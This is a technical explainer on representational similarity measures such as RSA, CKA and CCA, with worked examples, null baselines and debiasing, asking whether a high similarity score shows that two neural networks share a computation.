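# Representational Similarity Measures as Evidence That Two Neural Networks Share Computation

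## What it means for two networks to share a computation

Representational similarity measures compare two neural networks by their internal activity. A researcher feeds the same inputs to both networks, records the activity inside each, and reduces the two records to a single similarity score, usually between 0 and 1. One of the main methods came from neuroscience, where researchers used it to compare brain recordings with computer models. Machine-learning researchers now apply several such methods to pairs of artificial networks and often interpret a high score as a sign that the two networks compute the same thing in the same way. Whether the score supports that interpretation depends on what "the same way" means and on how often networks that work differently also score high.

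Whether two networks share a computation matters in practice. Working out the steps by which a network solves a task is slow, and it gets harder as networks grow. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that if a researcher could show that a small network takes the same steps as a large one, an analysis of the small one would apply to both. Engineers who build an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on each answer, want networks that differ, because members with the same faults cannot correct one another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists ensemble design among the uses of similarity measures. When a company runs many variants of one model, or two AI systems must act without communicating, it also matters whether the systems would make the same choices in untested situations.

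### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer, so a network *f* with *L* layers is the composition *f* = *f*_L ∘ … ∘ *f*_1. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, for example replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which varies with the network's input while the weights stay fixed.

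Now run *N* inputs through the network, stop at a layer with *D* units, and write down every activation. The result is a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, and this *N* × *D* matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. Here are two tiny ones, with invented numbers, for networks A and B:

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup is hot" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
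| "The soup is warm" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "The train is late" | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer with two units, and we record its activations on two sentences about soup and one about a train. The two activation matrices differ in every cell, but only because B's columns are A's columns in the other order, and the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Both networks place the two soup sentences close together and the train sentence far away. Measures such as RSA and CKA detect this kind of agreement because they compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another.

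Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights on a very large and general body of text, typically so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights further on narrower material, such as conversations, worked reasoning, or one particular task. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, and the model after it is a fine-tuned variant. The two have the same layers and units, and their weights often differ only a little.

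In a small experiment reported in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained six-layer networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned the networks on a new type of question, the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. After the fifth layer, the representation of all the cities is a matrix of 5,175 rows and 128 columns.

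### Four ways of being alike

Two networks have the same outputs if they give the same answer to each input, even if they work differently inside. They have similar representations if some similarity measure gives a high score when comparing a layer of one with a layer of the other. They share a computation if they take the same intermediate steps, meaning that stages in one match stages in the other closely enough that making the same change to a matching stage in each network changes both outputs in the same way. They have the same decision procedure if the part of the computation that chooses between options is the same in both.

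Two programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives quicksort and mergesort as two algorithms for one function, and both turn the list 5, 2, 8, 1 into 1, 2, 5, 8. Quicksort picks an element, say the 5, puts everything smaller on its left (2, 1) and everything larger on its right (8), and repeats this within each group. Mergesort cuts the list into halves (5, 2 and 8, 1), sorts each half, and then merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller front element. The finished lists don't distinguish the two programs, but changing the data partway through does. If the 8 is moved into the left-hand group after the first split, mergesort still gets the right answer, while quicksort, which never again compares that group with the 5, returns 1, 2, 8, 5.

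The decision procedure needs separate treatment because it may be a very small part of the whole. Suppose two lenders' programs compute credit scores by identical steps, but one approves applicants who score at least 600 and the other requires 650. These programs use different decision rules, but their internal values match until the final comparison, and their decisions differ only for applicants who score between the two cut-offs. Two programs could also share the 600-point rule but compute scores from different records, and so reach different decisions about many applicants.

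Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the gap (as it does with the lenders). Networks whose outputs agree may still have dissimilar representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved for a simple class of networks that the same representations can also serve different functions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but it defines representational similarity as agreement on the task of reconstructing the input, which the common scores do not test.

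### Agreement on the inputs that someone tried

Strictly speaking, two networks have the same outputs only if they agree on every possible input, and nobody can check that in practice. For programs in general the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. A network that accepts inputs of a fixed length has a finite number of possible inputs, so a full check is possible in principle, but there are far too many to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^94 prompts of twenty pieces.

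Researchers compare networks on a sample of inputs, which can hide differences between them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's pre-trained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The researchers then tested the models on sentences built to catch shallow strategies. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation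 Dissimilarity* (2023), which examines the same 100 models, those that did well on such sentences relied on syntax, while the others relied on something close to a tally of which words occur. Fine-tuning the same base model had produced at least two procedures that the standard test did not distinguish.

The same thing can happen a stage earlier, in pre-training. Yang and Park pre-trained 278 of their city networks, differing only in the random seed that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Their final pre-training losses (the error that training reduces) were within 5% of one another. All of them then learned the angle task on cities from the same part of the world, and the median run answered 89% of new questions of this kind correctly. On questions that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

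### When steps count as the same

Quicksort and mergesort are clearly different algorithms, but many pairs are harder to judge. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no single definition will settle every case. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes to 30 and 18, then to 12 and 18, and eventually reaches 6. The other version divides and keeps the remainder, so it goes directly from 48 to 12. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtraction version takes more steps and produces numbers that the other never does. The difference disappears, however, if both are written for a machine so primitive that it divides by repeated subtraction. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether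 two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Researchers already have a dispute of this type about neural networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Small changes in the training settings and starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms, including two they called Clock and Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) replies that the networks tend to arrive at a common geometric structure in their output scores, and that the disc shapes inside the Pizza networks are a flattened projection of the doughnut shape that the analysis starts from. Both descriptions may be right, because the networks can differ in their details and still be variations of a common approach. The reply covers only modular addition.

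A claim that two networks share a computation therefore has to specify a level of detail. For someone who wants to study one network to predict how another will respond to a change, the useful level is the one at which interventions have corresponding effects in both. This is why the definition above is based on interventions rather than resemblance.

### When a score is evidence

Nobody would need similarity scores if shared steps were directly visible. The score is a clue, and a clue supports a hypothesis only so far as it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

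odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a score this high if the two networks share the computation, divided by its probability if they do not.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher initially gives a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that two networks solve a task by the same steps, then measures a similarity score of 0.95. Suppose also that 90% of pairs that share the computation score at least 0.95, but so do 75% of pairs that don't, perhaps because all of them trained on similar text. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.3 and the probability to only about 23%. If only 5% of the non-sharing pairs scored that high, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise to about 82%. With the original 75%, a score below 0.95 would have been more informative, because its ratio is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4,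 which lowers the probability to about 9%.

Results from neighbouring layers of the same two networks are not independent, because whatever makes one layer score high without shared computation will probably do the same to the next. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply to about 6.2 and raise the 20% probability to roughly 61%, but results from ten neighbouring layers can't be combined this way.

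There are reasons to think that networks often get high similarity scores without sharing a computation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score uninterpretable without a baseline, and show that for common measures two completely independent representations can score well above zero. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, found in experiments that the networks with the most similar representations did not always compute the most similar functions. The same problem arises when models are compared with brains. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, and its internal activity correlates with brain scans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds high correlations for other models as well, including one without that kind of tuning, and concludes that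 the resemblance is weak evidence for a shared cognitive process.

Similarity scores can still carry information about shared computation. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) used an artificial network as the target and included the true source network among the candidates. The true source got the highest CKA score for the targets tested, though such a ranking can be correct even if every candidate scores high. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and built 100 networks from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Their method tests whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variants, altered only in parts that do not affect the answer, than to those of the other network. It returns a value near 1 when it cannot distinguish the other network from the variants.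 The value averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorters and counters. The method requires knowing in advance which parts of a network do not affect the answer.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative to shared computation a researcher has in mind. Beating a baseline of independent representations rules out only the possibility that the two networks are unrelated, which was never in doubt for a base model and its fine-tuned variant. The variant inherits the base model's weights, so its activations could resemble the base model's even if fine-tuning had changed the one step that determines a choice, such as by moving a cut-off from 600 to 650. Researchers need to know how often variants that decide differently still score 0.95 against each other. They could count this in a population like McCoy's 100 BERTs, whose weights are public.

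## Comparing the geometry of activations: RSA and CKA

Two layers can differ in the number and order of their units, so subtracting one activation matrix from the other isn't a useful comparison. RSA and CKA avoid this problem in almost the same way.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA came from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, pointed out that comparing a model directly with a brain requires defining which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or voxel (a small block of tissue that a scanner measures as one value). *Representational geometry*, a later review, adds that finding this correspondence can be difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

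RSA compares two systems without requiring a correspondence between their units. A researcher presents the same *N* inputs to both systems and records the activity. For each system, she calculates the distance between the activity patterns of every pair of inputs, which gives *N*(*N* − 1)/2 distances. She then lists the distances from each system in the same order and correlates the two lists to get the similarity score.

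The two soup sentences and the train sentence from the earlier table give three pairs to compare. In network A, the "hot" sentence has activations (0.9, 0.1) and the "warm" sentence has (0.7, 0.2), so their squared distance is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The squared distance from "hot" to "train" is 1.30, and from "warm" to "train" it is 0.85. Network B has the same columns in the other order. Order doesn't affect a sum over columns, so its squared distances are also 0.05, 1.30 and 0.85, and the two lists correlate perfectly.

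Real studies use more inputs. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* uses 96 images, half of them of animate things, to compare computational models with the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. For each model and each brain region, the researchers computed a 96 × 96 table of distances, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The distance from an image to itself is zero and every other distance appears twice, so each matrix contains 4,560 distinct distances.

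The recipe leaves open which distance to use and how to correlate the lists. The study of 96 images used 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activity patterns as the distance, while other researchers use Euclidean distance or its square. For the lists, Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of distances follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation replaces each distance by its rank and measures how closely the two orders match. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Kriegeskorte's team used Pearson for the distances and Spearman for the lists. *The topology of representational geometry* describes Spearman as the common choice in brain imaging.

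Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the distance matrix as a record of which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes the stronger claim that, when the noise is equally large in every direction, the full matrix captures the information available to any linear readout. The last step of RSA, however, reduces 4,560 pairs of distances to one number, which can hide a small but important difference between two matrices.

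### Centered kernel alignment

CKA uses dot products where RSA uses distances. The dot product of two inputs is the sum, over all units, of the activation for one input times the activation for the other. It is large and positive when both inputs produce large activations of the same sign in the same units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Statisticians have known its simplest version, linear CKA, as the RV coefficient since the 1970s.

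The calculation starts by centring the columns: for each unit, the researcher subtracts the unit's average activation over the inputs. Without this step, a unit that was always strongly active would add a large amount to every dot product and make all the inputs look alike. Let *X* and *Y* be the two centred matrices, with one row per input. Then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

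where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Each entry of *Y*ᵀ*X* pairs one unit of the second network with one unit of the first and measures how far they vary together. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, so it looks like a comparison of units. It is equally a comparison of inputs, because

‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² = tr(*X*ᵀ*Y* *Y*ᵀ*X*) = tr(*XX*ᵀ *YY*ᵀ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*XX*ᵀ)ᵢⱼ (*YY*ᵀ)ᵢⱼ

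The first equality holds because the squared norm of any matrix *M* is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *M*ᵀ*M*. The second holds because moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged. Entry (*i*, *j*) of *XX*ᵀ is the dot product of the first network's activations for inputs *i* and *j*, and *YY*ᵀ holds the same for the second network. The numerator therefore multiplies two input-by-input similarity matrices cell by cell and adds up the results.

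By the same identity, ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ equals ‖*XX*ᵀ‖, so linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, each treated as a vector of *N*² numbers. It can't be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it equals 1 only when one similarity matrix is a multiple of the other.

The "kernel" in the name is the function that measures how alike two inputs are. The dot product is the linear kernel. Another choice is the RBF kernel, which falls towards zero as the distance between two inputs grows, at a rate the researcher sets. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both kernels in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default.

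### Why RSA and CKA are nearly the same

Neuroscientists mostly use RSA and machine-learning researchers mostly use CKA, and the two groups rarely cite each other. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, argues that the difference is largely superficial. Write *K* for the matrix of dot products. The squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is

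*D*ᵢⱼ = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ

To centre the distance matrix, one subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column from each cell, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. The term *K*ᵢᵢ is constant along row *i* and *K*ⱼⱼ is constant down column *j*, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred matrix of dot products. The factor of −2 appears for both networks and cancels in the cosine. RSA on squared Euclidean distances therefore gives exactly the linear CKA score when the matrices are centred and compared by cosine. By the same algebra, CKA with an RBF kernel is a form of RSA in which large distances level off.

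Researchers usually leave out centring when they use RSA, which can raise the score. Williams gives a case with three inputs and two units per network in which CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest uncentred score possible for three points in a plane. He leaves open whether researchers should always centre, and his proof doesn't cover rank-based versions of RSA.

RSA on squared distances and linear CKA are nearly the same measurement, so a researcher who finds both scores high learns little more than she would from either one alone.

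### Four inputs and three networks

A small constructed example shows how two networks can have a high similarity score and still make different decisions. It uses four inputs and three properties, *t*, *d* and *e*, each coded as 1 if an input has it and −1 if it doesn't.

| Input | *t* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each column averages zero, and no two columns correlate. Network A has two units with activations 10*t* and *d*, network B has 10*t* and *e*, and network C has *t* and 10*d*. Each network outputs "yes" when its second unit is positive, so the outputs of A and C depend on *d* and those of B depend on *e*. A and C both output yes, no, yes, no, while B outputs yes, no, no, yes. A and B agree only on inputs 1 and 2, which is the half expected by chance.

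The denominator of the CKA of A and B is the norm of *X*ᵀ*X* for A times the same norm for B. The dot product of *t* with itself is 4, so 10*t* with itself gives 400, and *d* with itself gives 4. For A, then, *X*ᵀ*X* has 400 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its norm is √(400² + 4²) = √160,016. B and C have the same norm, so the denominator is 160,016. The only units of A and B that vary together are the two copies of 10*t*, so the numerator is 400² = 160,000. The CKA is 160,000/160,016 = 0.9999.

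For A and C, the two *t* units have a dot product of 10 × 4 = 40, and so do the two *d* units. The numerator is 40² + 40² = 3,200, so the score is 3,200/160,016 = 0.02. By CKA, A is almost unrelated to C, even though they always give the same answer, and almost identical to the network that disagrees with A on half the inputs.

RSA starts from the squared distances between the activations for each pair of inputs. In network A, a difference in *t* adds 400 to the squared distance, and a difference in *d* adds 4.

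| Pair of inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| 1 and 3 | 400 | 404 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 404 | 400 | 404 |
| 2 and 3 | 404 | 400 | 404 |
| 2 and 4 | 400 | 404 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 400 |

The distance lists for A and B have a Pearson correlation of 0.9998, because four of the six distances differ between the two networks, but only by about 1%. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances. With tied ranks averaged, the list for A becomes 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 and the list for B becomes 1.5, 5.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 1.5, and the correlation drops to 0.5. Ranking gives the small step from 400 to 404 as much weight as the large step from 4 to 400. This lowers the score for A and B, but A and C also have a Spearman correlation of 0.5, even though their Pearson correlation is −0.48. Without centring, the cosine between the distance lists of A and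 C is 0.51, while their CKA is 0.02. Williams describes this inflation.

The reason for these results is the weight that CKA gives to each direction in activation space. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the score in terms of principal components, the directions along which a representation varies most, second most, and so on. Up to normalisation, linear CKA is

Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩²

where *u*ᵢ is the pattern of the first network's *i*-th component across the inputs, λᵢ is the variance it accounts for, and *v*ⱼ and μⱼ are the same for the second network. Agreement between two components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. In A the *t* component has a variance of 400 (leaving out a constant factor) and the *d* component has 4. If B had decided by *d* too, the match would have added 4 × 4 = 16 to a numerator of 160,000 and raised the score from 0.9999 to 1. Activations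 ten times as large, in both networks, give a shared direction 10,000 times the weight.

High-variance directions dominate the score, but the network's decision may depend on a low-variance direction. A later layer can still use a weak signal because a large weight can compensate for a small activation.

The three networks are artificial, but trained networks can also have activations that vary a lot along directions the network uses little. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) inserted a linear map, which initially changed nothing, at one layer of a trained image classifier. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it while keeping the network's answers right. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Separately trained networks of the same general design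 had an average CKA of about 0.92 after a similar map had aligned them. The altered network is a real counterpart to network C, although it took deliberate training to produce.

In another experiment, the same team passed only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions of a layer's activity from one network to another. Choosing the dimensions that preserved the most variance gave lower accuracy than learning them by training on the task. The size of a principal component was a poor predictor of how much the later layers depended on it.

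### What a score should ignore

Network C is network A with the first unit multiplied by 0.1 and the second by 10. One might reasonably want a similarity measure that is unaffected by this rescaling. A measure is invariant to a change in a representation if the change leaves its score the same. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of change that researchers commonly consider. The table shows which of them leave linear CKA unchanged and which leave scores from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) unchanged.

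| Change to the activations | Distances between inputs | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | same | invariant | invariant |
| Rotation or reflection | same | invariant | invariant |
| Multiplying everything by one factor | all change by that factor | invariant | invariant |
| Adding a constant to each unit | same | invariant | invariant |
| Any invertible linear map | change unevenly | not invariant | invariant |
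| Invertible linear map plus constants | change unevenly | not invariant | invariant |

For RSA the answer depends on the distance. Rotation leaves Euclidean distances alone, but it can alter the correlation distance of the original method.

An invertible linear map mixes and stretches a layer's units in a way that can be undone. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017, with good reason, that a similarity measure should ignore such maps, because a matching change to the next layer's weights leaves the network's output the same. Suppose a layer's activations *X* go into a next layer with weights *W*, so that the next layer receives *XW*. If we replace *X* by *XM*, for an invertible matrix *M*, and *W* by *M*⁻¹*W*, the next layer still receives *XMM*⁻¹*W* = *XW*, and the network's output is unchanged for every input.

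Kornblith and colleagues have two objections to similarity measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. One is a theorem. Suppose two representations *X* and *Y* each have *N* inputs and *p* units, with *p* at least *N*, and the *N* rows of each are linearly independent (no row is a weighted sum of the others). Then any such measure gives *X* and *Y* the same score against any third representation *Z*.

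We can prove this by adding *p* − *N* rows to *X* to make a square invertible matrix *X*′, and doing the same to *Y* to get *Y*′. The matrix *M* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′ is invertible, and *X*′*M* = *Y*′. The first *N* rows of this equation give *XM* = *Y*. Since *M* is an invertible linear map, the score of *X* against *Z* must equal the score of *XM* against *Z*, which is the score of *Y* against *Z*.

If *Z* = *X*, then *Y* scores as high against *X* as *X* scores against itself. For example, with two inputs and two units, suppose one network has activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another has (3, 1) and (5, 2). The measure must score them as identical, as it would for almost any other activations. A researcher who studied a layer of 4,096 units with 4,000 prompts would get the top score for nearly every pair of networks, including networks with random activations. The score can be informative only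 when there are more inputs than units, and some image networks have layers with more units than their training sets have images.

The other objection is that scale carries information. Gradient descent first learns along the directions in which its input varies most, so stretching the activations would change what the network learned next. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components. On this view, weighting directions by their variance is deliberate, and the low score for A and C is correct because the two networks represent the inputs on very different scales. This objection is fair when comparing representations, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether the networks make similar decisions.

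### CCA, Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours

CCA finds the weighted sum of one network's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The simplest score is the average of these correlations. CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, so A and C score 1, since weighted sums of either network's units reproduce the other's units exactly. A and B score 0.5 because they share only *t*. In this example, CCA ranks the pairs in the same order as the decisions do.

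In real networks, many low-variance directions are noise, and plain CCA counts them as much as the rest. Two variants, SVCCA and PWCCA, try to correct for this. SVCCA first drops the smallest principal components, typically keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. In network A the *t* component alone accounts for 400/404, or 99.01%, so SVCCA discards the direction that determines A's output. PWCCA keeps every direction and weights each correlation by how much its direction contributes to the original activations.

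Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. A distance of 0 means a perfect match. Rotation can't stretch anything, so A and C stay far apart.

Nearest-neighbour measures record only which inputs are close together. For each input, they find the *k* closest inputs in each network and measure how much the two sets overlap. The mutual nearest neighbours score is the average fraction of the *k* neighbours that the sets share. These measures ignore large distances, but variance still determines which inputs count as neighbours. Input 1 is closest to input 2 in A and B, but to input 3 in C.

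| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the same decision | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.9998 | −0.48 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CCA, average correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match, 28.4 the maximum here) | 2.8 | 25.5 |

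### The layer-matching test

CKA owes much of its popularity to a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran in 2019. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights, then looked for the layer in one copy that was most similar to each layer in another. They reasoned that a sensible measure should usually pick the layer in the same position. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. They repeated the test with ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, which had twelve sublayers to match and four points in each where they could record activations.

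| Measure | Image classifiers, % correct | Transformers, % correct (range over four recording points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
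| CKA with an RBF kernel (medium width) | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

Linear regression here means predicting one layer's activations from the other's and scoring the fraction of variance explained. On the image classifiers, the CCA family did about as well as guessing, or worse, while linear CKA was almost perfect. The normalisation in the denominator of CKA mattered a great deal, because the numerator alone, which grows with the size of the activations, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

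CKA's results also matched a different kind of test, based on classification accuracy. In an image network eight times as deep as the original, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they did no further processing. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

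The matching test depends only on how the scores rank, so a measure can pass it even if every score is high. Interpreting a CKA of 0.95 between two particular networks also requires knowing the chance level, which varies with the number of inputs and units.

The Transformer results also got less attention than they deserved. The activations came from 75,804 pieces of text, and every measure did far better than chance. Plain CCA, scored by squared correlations, beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points, while linear CKA led 95.6% to 87.8% at the fourth. For language models, this test gives little reason to prefer linear CKA to the measures it replaced.

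## Why a score can be high when little is shared

The null baseline, or chance level, of a similarity measure is the score it gives two unrelated representations. For CKA, this baseline can be close to 1.

### Few inputs and wide layers

Suppose two activation matrices contain only independent random numbers. Each unit of one will still covary slightly with each unit of the other by chance. The positive and negative covariances would tend to cancel in a plain sum, but the numerator of CKA squares each one, so they add up. Gröger and colleagues calculate that, for units with a variance of 1 and *n* inputs, each pair of units contributes 1/(*n* − 1) on average. Layers with *d*₁ and *d*₂ units have *d*₁*d*₂ pairs, so the expected total is *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1).

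The denominator removes only part of this. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation from earlier work on the RV coefficient (linear CKA):

chance score ≈ *d*₁*d*₂ / √((*d*₁² + (*n* + 1)*d*₁)(*d*₂² + (*n* + 1)*d*₂))

If both layers have *d* units, this simplifies to *d*/(*d* + *n* + 1). The baseline grows roughly as *d*/*n* when *d* is small compared with the number of inputs, then levels off towards 1. For two layers of 4,096 units, the formula gives the following values. The last column is the baseline for mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 10.

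| Number of inputs | Linear CKA by chance | Mutual nearest neighbours by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.0025 |
| 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.00025 |
| 400,000 | 0.01 | 0.000025 |

The agreement comes from the diagonals of the input-by-input similarity matrices. A diagonal cell holds the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, which is about *d* for random activations. The other cells are around zero, give or take √*d*. In a very wide layer the diagonal therefore dominates, and both networks' matrices look like a multiple of the identity matrix, so they match because each input is similar to itself.

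The formula assumes that all units vary equally and independently. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so they behave like narrower layers and have a lower baseline than the table gives. Gröger's team compared pairs of image models from the same family, which differed only in width, on the same 1,024 images. They found that the score mismatched data could reach still grew with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88).

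Wide layers also inflate the scores of networks that do share something. In another calculation by the same team, every activation in both networks mixes a common signal with a private one, in proportions that give a true CKA of, for example, 0.25. As the layers get wider with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1.

Other measures have different baselines. For mutual nearest neighbours, the baseline is *k*/(*n* − 1) regardless of width, because if the two networks are unrelated, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one has a *k* in *n* − 1 chance of being among its *k* neighbours in the other. The baseline of RSA stays near zero because RSA correlates the distances between different inputs and leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix. Procrustes distance has the same problem as CKA.

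### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of many scores is higher than a typical one even if all of them are accidents. For unrelated networks and *M* pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum is at most

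*μ* + 3*σ*√(log *M*)

where *μ* is the average chance score and *σ* describes how widely chance scores spread around it. The proof doesn't require the pairs to be independent, which matters because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

The extra term grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, *M*. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 80-layer networks have 6,400, but √(log *M*) rises only from 2.2 to 3.0. Larger models are usually wider as well as deeper, though, so both effects raise their scores. In a simulation with random activations and eight times as many units per layer as inputs, the highest CKA was larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2, even though the networks were unrelated.

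### Correcting for chance

Debiased CKA deals with width by leaving out the diagonal. Let *K* and *L* be the similarity matrices of the two networks with every diagonal cell set to zero, let *k*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ be the sums of their *i*-th rows, and let Σ*K* and Σ*L* be the sums of all their cells. The calculation replaces the numerator of CKA with

H(*K*, *L*) = [ Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ + (Σ*K*)(Σ*L*)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*l*ᵢ/(*n* − 2) ] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

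and divides by √(H(*K*, *K*) H(*L*, *L*)). The second and third terms do the centring, adjusted for the missing diagonal. Unrelated representations now score around zero, and can score slightly below it.

Murphy's team used CKA to compare two image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at the same pictures, 720 of them in the fMRI data. They also shuffled the recordings, so that the network's response to one picture was paired with the brain's response to another. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correctly ordered fMRI data than for the shuffled data, and for MEG the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly ordered fMRI data, and zero for correctly ordered MEG data. With debiased CKA, early visual areas also matched early network layers best, an established finding that ordinary CKA had obscured.

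Shuffling also works as a correction in its own right. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues applies to any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score for the two representations.
2. Put the rows of one matrix in a random order, so that inputs no longer correspond, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the original one. The threshold is the score 95% of the way up (the 191st of 201).
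4. The *p*-value is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original, plus 1, divided by the total number of scores.
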